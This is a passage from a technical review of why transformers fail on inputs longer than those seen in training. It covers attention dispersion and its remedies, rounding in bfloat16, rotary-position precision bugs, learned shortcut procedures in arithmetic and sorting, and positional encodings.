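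Gollapudi and colleagues found more direct evidence by letting only the 256 documents with the best scores in a middle layer through to the later layers. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%. Removing most of the competing documents thus closed most of the gap with a conventional retrieval system built on the same base model, which reached 20.2%.

Writing out more reasoning does not reliably help. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to find a bug in a code repository or an error in a list of bank transactions, and added text around the relevant line without changing it. Accuracy dropped sharply as the input grew, and extra reasoning tokens helped on short inputs but made little difference on long ones. Each new token gets its information through the same attention heads, so its attention weight on the relevant line limits how much of that line it can pick up.

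### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to lower the temperature when a head's attention weights are too spread out. Veličković and colleagues did this to their trained networks without retraining them, but accuracy on maximum retrieval rose only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. The wrong item sometimes has the top score, and a lower temperature then gives it even more weight. In a Gemma model, the same rule worked only after fine-tuning with it in place, partly because numbers in that test spanned several tokens, so focusing on just one token would have been wrong. With fine-tuning, it improved results on nearly all of 30 textbook algorithms.

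Another approach is to multiply every score by s · log n, for a constant s. A margin of g then becomes s · g · log n, and the right position's weight is about 1/(1 + n^(1 − sg)), which approaches 1 as n grows if sg is greater than 1. Chiang and Cholak used a log n factor in their work on parity, and the Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, use related rules. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which log n is the critical rate. With weaker scaling, all the token vectors collapse onto one direction, and with stronger scaling, each token attends only to itself, so the tokens stop exchanging information.

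But the right factor depends on how a head's scores are distributed, and it is not always log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, define N(t) as the number of positions whose scores lie within t of the top score, and prove that the critical factor is the largest value of log N(t)/t. If every other score is below the top score by the same gap Δ, this is log n/Δ, which gives the familiar rule. In maximum retrieval, if the score rises linearly with priority, the gap between the top two items shrinks like 1/n. The factor then has to grow in proportion to n, far faster than log n. Shrinking gaps therefore worsen dispersion as well as making the top scores harder to distinguish at limited precision.

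The factor also varies between practical models. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window, it performed best with log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned a separate factor for each length during training, the power was 0.4 to 0.5.

Sparse attention gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with entmax, which turns a score s into the weight

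max(0, (α − 1)s − τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Here α > 1 controls how sparse the weights are, and τ is the threshold that makes them sum to 1. With α = 2, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a threshold of 1 and weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives the first position a weight of only 0.79. Adding a million more positions with a score of 0 would not change the threshold, so the first position would keep its weight of 1.

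Entmax can cut off relevant positions when there are many of them. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to scale its scores with length. A network trained this way on 64 tokens reached 95.3% on a lookup task with 65,000 tokens. Applying softmax to only the k highest scores also avoids dispersion. *DashAttention* (2026) gives a short proof that the entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, can't exceed log k however long the input is. Top-k softmax ignores every position outside the top k, so it works only if the right position already scores high enough to be included.

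Normalization after attention can help when the useful signal has become small but still points in the right direction. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the network receives a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not in the list. A head with uniform attention can solve it. If the head's scores for absent tokens exceed those for listed tokens by more than C on lists of one and two tokens, then, under a further condition on how strongly each token affects the scores, the gap at length s is more than 2C/s. Absent tokens still score higher on long lists, but the gap shrinks because the head divides by the length. Rescaling the head's output to a standard size can undo that division.

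Networks with this rescaling also did better on longer inputs in maximum retrieval and in a bracket task with limited nesting depth. But rescaling can't remove the values of wrong positions. In the language model of Gollapudi and colleagues, the output consisted mostly of these values and was already nearly full size, so rescaling could restore little. Normalizing after each step, as the original transformer did, can also make training unstable at the start, so many later designs normalize before each step instead.

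Zero temperature removes dispersion completely, but it makes training harder. The choice of a top position jumps from one candidate to another, so it provides no useful gradient, and Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers with hard attention tend not to train well. Mohsenvand avoids this problem by using exact yes-or-no tests to compute the answer and the slope of a smooth curve to update the weights. Pure hard attention also can't compute majority, although Mohsenvand's layer keeps counts as well as the best candidate. Some trained versions have been proved correct at every size. However, the layer needs a separate state for every pair of items, and its work per round grows with the cube of the number of items. For 1,000 items, that means a billion combinations per channel.

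### Tasks that need no sharpness

Dispersion can't explain failures on tasks where a head should spread its attention. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its value depends on only a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum is one example. Majority needs only an average, which isn't sharp, and full dispersion produces the uniform weights that compute it. The trained networks that lost accuracy on longer majority strings must therefore have failed for another reason. The same goes for the running count of open brackets in Dyck-1.

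Sharpening can even break such a head. Suppose a trained head for majority gives 1s a score 0.1 higher than 0s. Each 1 then gets about 1.1 times the weight of each 0, which changes the answer only when the two counts are close. Multiplying the scores by log n increases this ratio to n^0.1, which is about 2 at n = 1,000, so the network would report a majority of 1s in a string with only 40% 1s. Using one scaling rule for all heads is therefore risky, and Vasylenko and colleagues found that different heads in one language model learned clearly different ways of scaling with length.

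The view therefore applies to tasks that require finding a few positions among many, such as copying, sorting and k-hop induction. Even on these tasks, the length at which accuracy drops depends on the margins a network has learned. All of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks use softmax, but only some fail on longer lists, so softmax alone can't explain the difference.

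## The view that rounding erases the differences the algorithm needs

When attention spreads over more positions, each position contributes less to the output. In exact arithmetic, a later layer can still use a tiny contribution. For example, the parity network of Chiang and Cholak works at length 1,000 with a final signal of about 0.0000015. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so a small contribution can vanish when it is added to a larger number. On this view, rounding in ordinary number formats already breaks learned procedures on inputs of a few hundred positions, even though attention weights themselves round to zero only at many millions.

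### Counting in bfloat16

Suppose a network counts by adding 1 to a stored number each time a certain symbol appears. In bfloat16 the count stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between the neighbouring values 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256 after every addition.

Transformers more naturally count by averaging, as the hand-built majority head does, and different averages can also round to the same number. In a string of 1,000 symbols, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501, but both round to 0.5 in bfloat16 because the next number it can represent is about 0.504. There are only 129 bfloat16 numbers from 0.5 to 1, so in strings much longer than 256 symbols, some different counts must round to the same number.

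The loss depends on how the network represents the count. If every 1 has the value +1 and every 0 the value −1, the two averages become 0 and 0.002, which stay distinct in bfloat16 because its numbers are much closer together near zero. A majority head built this way would still work at lengths where the version that averages zeros and ones fails. It still couldn't count exactly, since 900 and 901 ones would give 0.800 and 0.802, which round to the same number.

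The problem predates transformers and also affects recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a vector forward. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav studied it in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). One kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, can add 1 to a stored number at every step, so it can count as high as the number format allows. Another, the GRU, keeps its stored numbers within a fixed range, so it has to represent larger counts with ever finer fractions. In their experiments, trained LSTMs learned to count and extended to longer strings much better than GRUs. An attention average has the same problem as the GRU because it also represents every count within a fixed range.

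### Representational collapse

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that certain pairs of inputs become harder to tell apart as they get longer, which they call representational collapse. Take a string of n tokens and the same string with its last token repeated once more. Suppose that all vectors are bounded and that the influence of the positional encoding fades to zero with distance. Then for any ε > 0, the final vectors at the ends of the two strings differ by less than ε once n is large enough.

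The proof compares the last positions of the two strings, which start with the same vector because they hold the same token. Their attention averages can differ because the longer string includes one extra token, but that token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They can also differ because every earlier token is one step further away, which can change its attention score. The assumption about positions limits this change, because the scores of distant tokens hardly change and the few nearby tokens have a vanishing share of the weight. The feed-forward network is continuous, so it keeps the two vectors close, and the argument repeats in the next layer.

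In exact arithmetic, the two vectors can stay different however long the strings get, but in a fixed-precision format they eventually round to the same numbers. The model must then give both strings the same answer, so if the task is to count the repeated token, at least one answer is wrong.

The argument depends on the assumption about positions. If shifting a string by one place turned the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the softmax weights would differ by a total of about 0.92 at every even length. Barbero and colleagues concede that rotary encoding, which most current language models use, may not always satisfy the assumption. They also tested rotary encoding, two other encodings and NoPE in an untrained one-layer transformer with random queries and keys. The final vectors converged at similar lengths in all four cases, though training could still produce weights that avoid the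 collapse.

Their evidence from language models is now mainly historical because Google replaced both models long ago. They asked Gemma 7B how many ones a string of ones contained, then added another one to the string. At around 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors for the two strings was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits came before the ones at the end. When they asked Gemma to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well separated.

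Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first, and much better when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The effect of the hint is hard to explain by rounding, because the same string could still lead to the right answer. On counting tasks, the model often answered 100 once the true count was around 100 or more, which they interpret as estimating rather than counting. A model that estimates would make such mistakes even in exact arithmetic. None of these tests changed the number format, so they show that the vectors converge but not that rounding caused the wrong answers.

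Over-squashing is a related loss of information that can occur without rounding. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much the final vector changes when one input token's vector changes slightly. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route from that token to the last position, then adds up the products. Causal masking only lets information stay in place or move right, so in a two-layer network with 300 tokens, the first token has 300 routes to the end and the last token has one. Early tokens therefore have more ways to affect the final vector, which fits Gemini's better performance when the zero came first. But the result is only an upper bound, and it treats the attention weights as independent of the input, so it allows for a loss without proving that one occurs.

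### Rotary positions

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In exact arithmetic, only the difference between two angles affects the attention score, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens, not their positions in the text. Rounding can interfere with this when the computer calculates the angles and when it stores the rotated vectors.

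Software errors show the first problem most clearly. Daniel and Michael (2024) reported in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* that one implementation of Gemma stored position numbers in bfloat16, which turned both 8,190 and 8,191 into 8,192. Two years later, the same mistake affected the image generator Ideogram 4 in diffusers, an open-source library. Image positions in Ideogram 4 start at 65,536, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 512 apart. According to diffusers' *Fix Ideogram4MRoPE collapsing under torch.autocast (compute rotary in float32)*, all the positions in an image rounded to the same value and the picture became a flat colour. Calculating the angles in float32 solved the problem without changing the weights. The developers found the same fault in their code for three other models.

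Rounding also affects models whose angles are correct. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) added the same constant to every position in texts of 4,096 tokens, using Llama-2-7B. This should not change the attention weights, but in bfloat16 it did. In float32 the effect disappeared. The first token accounted for most of the change, and the error in its scores grew as the text got longer.

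The evidence that this error harms performance is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the model on sequences of 128,000 tokens, each containing several documents that could not attend to one another. One version restarted the position numbers at every document and the other did not. The two would be equivalent in exact arithmetic. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts, restarting the numbers raised the score at full length from 64.3 to 65.8 with one training set, but only from 64.0 to 64.1 with another. These differences could be partly due to chance, since tiny rounding differences can also make two training runs diverge. Both versions used bfloat16, and a version trained in float32 would have been a more direct test.

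Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, makes the much stronger claim that bfloat16 would limit the base, a setting in rotary encoding, to about 128. A larger base makes the slowest pair rotate less per position, by 1/base radians, and Liu argues that positions become indistinguishable when this step is smaller than the resolution of the number format. But when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token sequences with bfloat16 attention, a base of 500 gave an average RULER score of 20.8, while 600,000 gave 82.7 and even a billion gave 78.5. This limit can't be right for models like this one, which calculate the angles in float32 and have many faster-rotating pairs.

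### Arithmetic at low precision

Arithmetic should be especially sensitive to rounding, because one wrong intermediate result can make the answer wrong. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, study transformers that write out each answer digit by digit. They prove that a fixed-precision transformer of constant depth can add two n-digit numbers if its width grows like n². Adding arbitrarily many numbers, or multiplying two numbers, requires a width that grows faster than any polynomial. With log precision, a constant width is enough for addition, and a width that grows like n² is enough for multiplication.

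Adding many numbers is harder because the total of a column grows with the number of digits in the column, until a single low-precision number can't hold it. If each number is 0 or 1, their sum also determines whether 0 or 1 is in the majority, and the majority function is outside AC0.

Feng and colleagues trained three-layer and five-layer networks from scratch, in either float32 or bfloat16. For the sum of two 32-digit decimal numbers, accuracy was 99.2% in float32 and 94.1% in bfloat16. For the sum of three binary numbers, accuracy stayed nearly perfect in float32 but dropped sharply in bfloat16 between 7 and 10 digits. For multiplication, accuracy in bfloat16 dropped sharply at 13 binary digits.

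The test with three numbers does not confirm the theory, though it appears to. Three binary digits in a column add up to at most 3, which fits in two binary digits. A network can therefore turn three numbers into two with the same total in one step, by working on each column separately, and then add those two. The theorem applies only when the number of addends grows, as it does in multiplication. Float32 is also a fixed-precision format, so the theorem can't by itself explain why one format succeeds and the other fails at 10 digits.

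More likely, bfloat16 made training harder. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to additions inside attention whose bfloat16 rounding errors tended to go in the same direction, so they accumulated instead of cancelling out. The arithmetic experiments compared networks trained and tested in float32 with networks trained and tested in bfloat16. Running the float32 networks in bfloat16 without retraining would have shown whether rounding breaks a procedure the network has already learned.

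Feng and colleagues came closer to this with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the original model in bfloat16 with a quantized version that stores each weight in only 4 bits. When the models added three decimal numbers, quantization lowered accuracy by nearly 20% on longer numbers. However, their method rounds the weights, so it changes the learned procedure instead of leaving it intact and rounding its intermediate results. Accuracy can also fall sharply with length when the format stays the same. In the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy at adding three numbers without written steps fell from 99.8% at three digits to 38.5% at nine.

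### Outputs that change between runs

In bfloat16, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 256 if the computer adds from left to right, but 258 if it adds the two ones first. The order of addition can therefore change a model's output. Following work at Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this happens in practice because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how it groups the additions. The same prompt can then produce slightly different numbers, even if the model always chooses the most probable token.

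*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by running the same models in 12 combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. Accuracy varied less in float16 and hardly at all in float32.

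The outputs diverge where the probabilities of the two most likely tokens are a fraction of a percent apart, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). One changed token can then send the rest of a long solution in another direction. This has more chances to happen in longer outputs, so rounding does matter more with length. But a changed token can correct an answer as well as spoil it, and variation between runs doesn't imply lower accuracy on average. The disturbance inside the model can also be slight. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the batch size leaves the internal vectors for prompt tokens largely unchanged.

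### Changing only the precision

Graphics cards usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in float32 and round only the total. A head that sums 1,000 ones this way does not get stuck at 256. This partly rebuts the argument that rounding erases the needed differences, but the head still has to store its output, and an average of 0.501 becomes 0.5 in bfloat16. *CoRun* (2026) likewise reports that adding at higher precision reduces the variation between runs without eliminating it.

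Switching the whole network to float32 is a better test. Float32 has 16 more significand bits than bfloat16, so its steps are 65,536 times finer. The majority head that averages zeros and ones can give the same result for opposite answers from length 513 in bfloat16, but only from about 34 million in float32. Even if the critical difference shrinks like 1/n², the length at which rounding erases it grows by a factor of 256. A failure caused by rounding should therefore disappear from the tested range, or at least appear only at much longer lengths.

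Besides the six-layer network that struggled within its training range, Brösamle and Eckstein trained other Sudoku networks on solutions of at most 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. These networks failed on puzzles that needed significantly longer solutions, and their accuracy curves had the same shape when they were trained and run in float32. This is the most direct evidence against rounding as a general explanation of failures beyond the training length, although it covers only one task.

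| Experiment | Weights | Lower precision | Higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image positions in Ideogram 4 | Same | All positions equal | Positions distinct |
| Llama-2-7B with shifted positions | Same | Attention changes | Effect disappears |
| Reasoning model on 12 hardware and batch settings | Same | Accuracy varies by up to 9% | Almost no variation |
| Llama-3.1-8B adding three numbers | Rounded to 4 bits in one version | Up to nearly 20% less accurate | Original accuracy |
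| Small networks adding three binary numbers | Trained separately | Sharp drop at 7 to 10 digits | Nearly perfect |
| Six-layer networks solving Sudokus | Trained separately | Fail well beyond training length | Fail in the same way |

The first three experiments change only the arithmetic, and they show that rounding can erase positions, distort attention and change answers. But none of them tests a network on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The Sudoku experiment does, and precision made no visible difference there.

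Rounding can even help. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) note in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that if attention scores grow with log n, the weights of all but the top-scoring positions eventually round to zero, which prevents dispersion.

Whether rounding breaks an algorithm depends on the size of the differences it relies on. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that in earlier hand-built transformers, the gaps between attention scores shrink as the input grows, and one such construction already confuses position 7 with position 6 in bfloat16. Their own construction avoids this because its scores stay well separated. To predict when rounding will matter in a trained network, researchers therefore need to know not only the algorithm's steps but also how large the gaps are and how quickly they shrink with length.

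## The view that training settles on a different procedure

A small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers correctly gives 1,054 for 349 + 705, but it also gives 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, instead of 4,054. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared this network with the formula (a mod 1,000) + (b mod 1,000), which ignores everything above the hundreds digit. The two agreed on every pair of numbers below 10,000. The network was almost perfect at adding new pairs of three-digit numbers but got every sum of longer numbers wrong. Every thousands digit in its training inputs was a padding zero, so a network that ignores those digits fits the data as well as one that uses them.

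Failures like this occur when training finds a procedure that matches the general algorithm at the training length but differs from it at other lengths. They can occur even when the weights could express the general algorithm, attention is not spread thinly and there is no rounding. Both procedures have the same training loss, so which one training finds depends on other factors, such as the architecture and the starting weights. Because this view can explain any failure after the fact, it is most convincing when researchers can name the other procedure and predict its wrong answers, as they can here using the formula.

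### Shortcuts that count

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. A recurrent network can copy this loop directly. A transformer has too few layers to do this on a long string and must reach the same states in fewer steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, that correctly reproduces the automaton's states with a depth that grows more slowly than T. Every automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T, built by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, and many automata need only constant depth.

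Parity needs only one layer. A head with uniform attention counts the 1s, and the feed-forward network works out whether the count is odd. An ordinary feed-forward network can't alternate between odd and even indefinitely as the count grows, so it has to store the answer for each count separately, and it learns answers only for the counts in the training data. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 random 100-bit strings contain more than 70 1s, while a random 200-bit string contains about 100.

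Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output a finite automaton's state at every position of strings of length 100. For each automaton they tried, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of that length. On parity, accuracy fell when they changed the share of 1s without changing the length, and it was poor on strings whose number of 1s was rare in training. A network that first counts the 1s would fail in this way, although they did not trace the computation inside the network. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Unfamiliar positions caused some of that drop, since randomly shifting the position numbers during training reduced it, but the networks still made mistakes.

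### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Parity is also hard to learn in the first place, and sensitivity offers an explanation. Let f be a function that answers +1 or −1 for a string of n bits, and let s(x, f) be the number of bits in x that would change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings:

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f).

For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity on strings of n bits is n. For the majority of three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. For large n, the average sensitivity of majority is about 0.8√n, or about 8 for 101 bits.

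Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only with very finely tuned weights. Without layer normalization, the effect of one flipped bit shrinks like 1/n, as Hahn had shown, so the network has to magnify it. Layer normalization can do so because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which may be tiny. If B is the combined magnification across the layers, H is the number of heads, and C is a number that grows with the size of the weights, then for a typical network

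C · E[B²] ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where E is the average over all strings. For parity, the right-hand side grows like √(n/log n), so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority, it shrinks towards zero.

Strong magnification makes the network fragile, because a small random change to the weights usually alters the magnification and makes the network much less sensitive to its input. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for a wide enough network that computes parity, even the tiniest random change to the weights alters the output on sufficiently long strings by a mean square of about 1 or more. Since the right answers are +1 and −1, a network that always output 0 would also have a mean squared error of 1. Weights that work at every length are therefore isolated, and training would have to reach them exactly.

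Their experiments fit this account. In networks trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the output's fragility increased with length for parity but hardly changed for majority. When a network learned parity at length 25, its fragility jumped just as its error fell to zero. Training also seems to favor less sensitive functions when more than one fits the data. When transformers were trained on a random function's outputs for some of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, the function they learned over all the strings was less sensitive than the original.

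The theorem applies only to very long strings and networks without causal masking, and it describes the shape of the error surface, not the path that training takes across it. Of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, it is the only one about learnability, but it covers only functions with a single output, so it does not apply to sorting. Low sensitivity also does not guarantee length generalization, since some networks trained on majority lose accuracy on longer strings.

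### Two ways to sort

Sorting provides the most detailed evidence for this view, because Gatmiry and colleagues found two procedures in networks of the same design and examined both. The networks have two layers with one head each and were trained on lists of 16 numbers. At each step they must find the next number above the one they just wrote, a task a single attention layer could do.

The networks that can still sort without their second attention layer use a one-stage procedure, and these are the ones that fail on longer lists. The networks that need both layers use a two-stage procedure, which works almost perfectly on longer lists.

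In a one-stage network, the first attention layer gives most weight to the right number but also some to slightly larger ones. The feed-forward layers then seem to pick the right number out of this blend. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the weight, compared with about 1.5 in a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the first layer spreads its attention over 8.7 numbers in a one-stage network, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

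In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps between the number just written and the next one, and the second layer handles large gaps. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a chosen number, the output changed at nearly every gap size. When they redirected the first layer's direct contribution in the same way, the output sometimes followed it at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20.

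At intermediate gaps, the first layer appears to help the second by setting an upper limit on the search. When the current number was 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger one, the second layer usually attended to a number between the two. The number the second layer attended to rose with the one forced on the first layer, but levelled off at about 300.

Gap size matters because longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded. Suppose a list contains K different numbers chosen at random from 1 to N. They divide the range into K + 1 gaps that add up to N + 1, so the mean gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). Of the C(N, K) possible choices, C(N − 1, K − 1) make a given gap equal to 1, so the probability that the next number is exactly one higher is K/N. For N = 512:

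| | 16 numbers | 32 numbers | 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 30.2 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Chance that the next number is one higher | 3.1% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Chance that the next four numbers all follow consecutively | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 16 |

A single pair of adjacent integers is not especially rare, since 38% of 16-number lists contain at least one. But the training data lack long runs of adjacent integers, which one-stage networks handle badly. In a list of 256 numbers, by contrast, the numbers are crowded together almost everywhere.

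Changing the training length supports this explanation. When the numbers ranged from 1 to 256, even one-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers sorted a full run of consecutive integers perfectly. But the largest gap that the networks could cross shrank as the training lists got longer. When the training lists were shorter than 16 numbers, even two-stage networks did not extend perfectly to longer lists. Both procedures work on gaps that are familiar from training, and the two-stage procedure handles a wider range of them.

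### When the simpler procedure extends further

Gatmiry and colleagues found that neither one-stage nor two-stage networks do better on every task, so the simpler, one-stage solution does not always generalize better. When they trained the same kind of network to find the minimum of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed, the one-stage networks did better on longer lists.

The two-stage networks did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in long lists. The one-stage networks did better with crowding but worse with repeated numbers. This explanation is tentative, since repeats also become more common as lists grow. In a third task, paying out an amount by always taking the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to extend further, but the difference was less clear than in sorting. To predict which procedure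 will extend, researchers need to know not only how many stages it has but also which inputs it gets wrong and whether longer inputs contain more of them.

### From two digits to three

In arithmetic, a single drop in accuracy can result from several separate errors. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small GPT on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and tested it on three-digit numbers. The training data include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so they contain every rule needed for column addition.

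The network failed on a wider layout even when the numbers were no larger. It solved 92.0% of sums written like 49+07=056, but only 0.08% of the same sums written with an extra zero, like 049+007=0056. Including the wider layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44.3%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 58.9%, so a network this small may not have had the capacity to learn both.

The largest training sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so in training the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 and always equals the carry from the tens column. On three-digit sums, even after the layout was partly repaired, the network still strongly favored the carry over the true hundreds digit. Shintani reversed this bias by adding targeted examples, but adding the same amount of duplicated training data did not. With the targeted examples, the share of sums with correct thousands and hundreds digits rose from 0.02%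 to 68.9% among those with no carry into the hundreds.

Even then, the network got only 3.3% of these sums fully right, because it often got the tens and ones digits wrong when the upper digits were correct. Training it to produce the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 31.0% for an equal amount of control data. In a larger network trained the same way, at least 95% of the remaining errors with correct upper digits had only the tens digit wrong.

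Reading the hundreds digit as a carry gives the right answer on every training sum, so it is the same kind of mistake as adding modulo 1,000. The evidence for it is less complete, because Shintani studied outputs, scores and attention patterns but did not trace the full computation. The later stages are also not strictly failures of length generalization, because once the training data includes the wider layout, the test strings contain larger numbers but are not longer than the training strings.

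### What transformers share across lengths

If a transformer learns one general procedure, training at one length should help at others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this by measuring how many examples a network needs. Let Nₙ be the smallest training set from which it learns a task at length n alone, and let N_joint be the smallest from which it learns every length from 2 to L. They define the sharing factor as

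κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

If training examples at one length help the model at other lengths, κ is greater than 1. A value near 1 suggests that the model learns a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 suggests that learning one length interferes with learning another.

On addition modulo 5 with up to 10 numbers, six-layer transformers had a κ near or below 1 in every format. κ was lowest, at 0.28, when they read the whole input and then wrote out the running totals. They also learned most efficiently in this format. They needed about 30 examples to learn length 10 alone, but about 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10. An LSTM that gave the running total after each number needed 70 examples for length 10 and 107 for the whole range.

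At twice the training length, the transformers were close to chance in every setting, while LSTMs that output running totals as they read were usually perfect. When the LSTMs had to read the whole input before writing the totals, their κ fell to about 1 and they did not generalize to the longer inputs either. Sharing therefore accompanies length generalization even within one architecture, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

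But κ counts training examples and doesn't measure what happens inside a network, so a low value can't prove that a transformer contains separate solutions. The transformers also used GPT-2's design, which learns a separate vector for each position. The vectors for positions beyond the training length are untrained, which alone could make the network fail.

### When retraining removes the failure

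Changing the starting weights can be enough to remove the failure. Gatmiry and colleagues normally drew the starting weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01, and in one setting 26% of networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. The architecture, data and number format stayed the same, so none of these three can by itself make failure inevitable at the lengths tested.

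The other explanations can still be relevant. A one-stage sorter spreads its attention over more candidates as the list grows, so dispersion may contribute to its failure. But one-stage procedures do not always fail. In one experiment, all the networks with two heads in each layer were one-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists correctly.

Different supervision can also help. The transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues learned parity for lengths up to 10 but not up to 20 when trained on only the final answer, and for lengths up to 30 when trained on the parity at every position. This difference in supervision may explain why the networks of Liu and colleagues learned parity at length 100, while those of Altabaa and colleagues could not fit even their training data.

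Liu and colleagues got perfect accuracy on longer strings by having the network write out each state and by favouring attention to recent tokens. Each new parity then depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant. In a similar test by Hahn and Rofin, solutions were still not fragile at lengths of around 300. However, writing out steps does not reliably solve the problem on its own. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers wrote out running totals and still failed at twice the training length. Success with written steps is also weaker evidence about the original task, because writing them gives the network more rounds of computation.

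More training data helps mainly when it includes examples on which the general algorithm and the network's learned procedure give different answers. Shintani's duplicated sums include no such examples, because both ways of reading the hundreds digit give the right answer on them. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks on the largest sets available, up to 16 million examples, and tested them at twice the training length, where the transformers still did no better than chance.

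## The view that position encoding and input format cause the failure

An input longer than the training length contains positions that the network never met in training. Many engineers consider this the main cause of failure. On their view, the network has learned the right algorithm but can't find the tokens the algorithm needs, so a better positional encoding or input format should repair it. Most studies of length generalization treat the encoding as the key, as Lin, Yao and colleagues note in *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?*

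### How a transformer marks positions

An absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the token's vector. In GPT-2's design, the vectors for positions beyond the training length are untrained. Lin and colleagues trained a network of this design to infer a linear function from up to 40 examples, and it failed on inputs with more examples.

A relative encoding instead adds to the attention score a number that depends on the distance between two tokens. If the network learns a separate number for each distance, it has none for distances that did not occur in training. ALiBi avoids this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each position of distance, but distant tokens then get very little weight. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, the score of a token 200 positions back drops by 20, which divides its weight by about 485 million.

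In rotary encoding, each pair of numbers in a query or key rotates with position at its own speed. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair needs about 63,000 positions for a full turn. Training on inputs of 4,096 tokens covers less than a tenth of that turn, so longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training. Engineers can scale down the position numbers to fit a longer input into the trained range, but neighbouring tokens then lie closer together than in training, so the network usually needs some fine-tuning.

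A transformer without position encoding still gets some information about position from causal masking. For example, a head with uniform attention gives the first token a weight of 1/i at position i. But these weights become hard to tell apart on long inputs, since 1/200 and 1/201 differ by only 0.000025.

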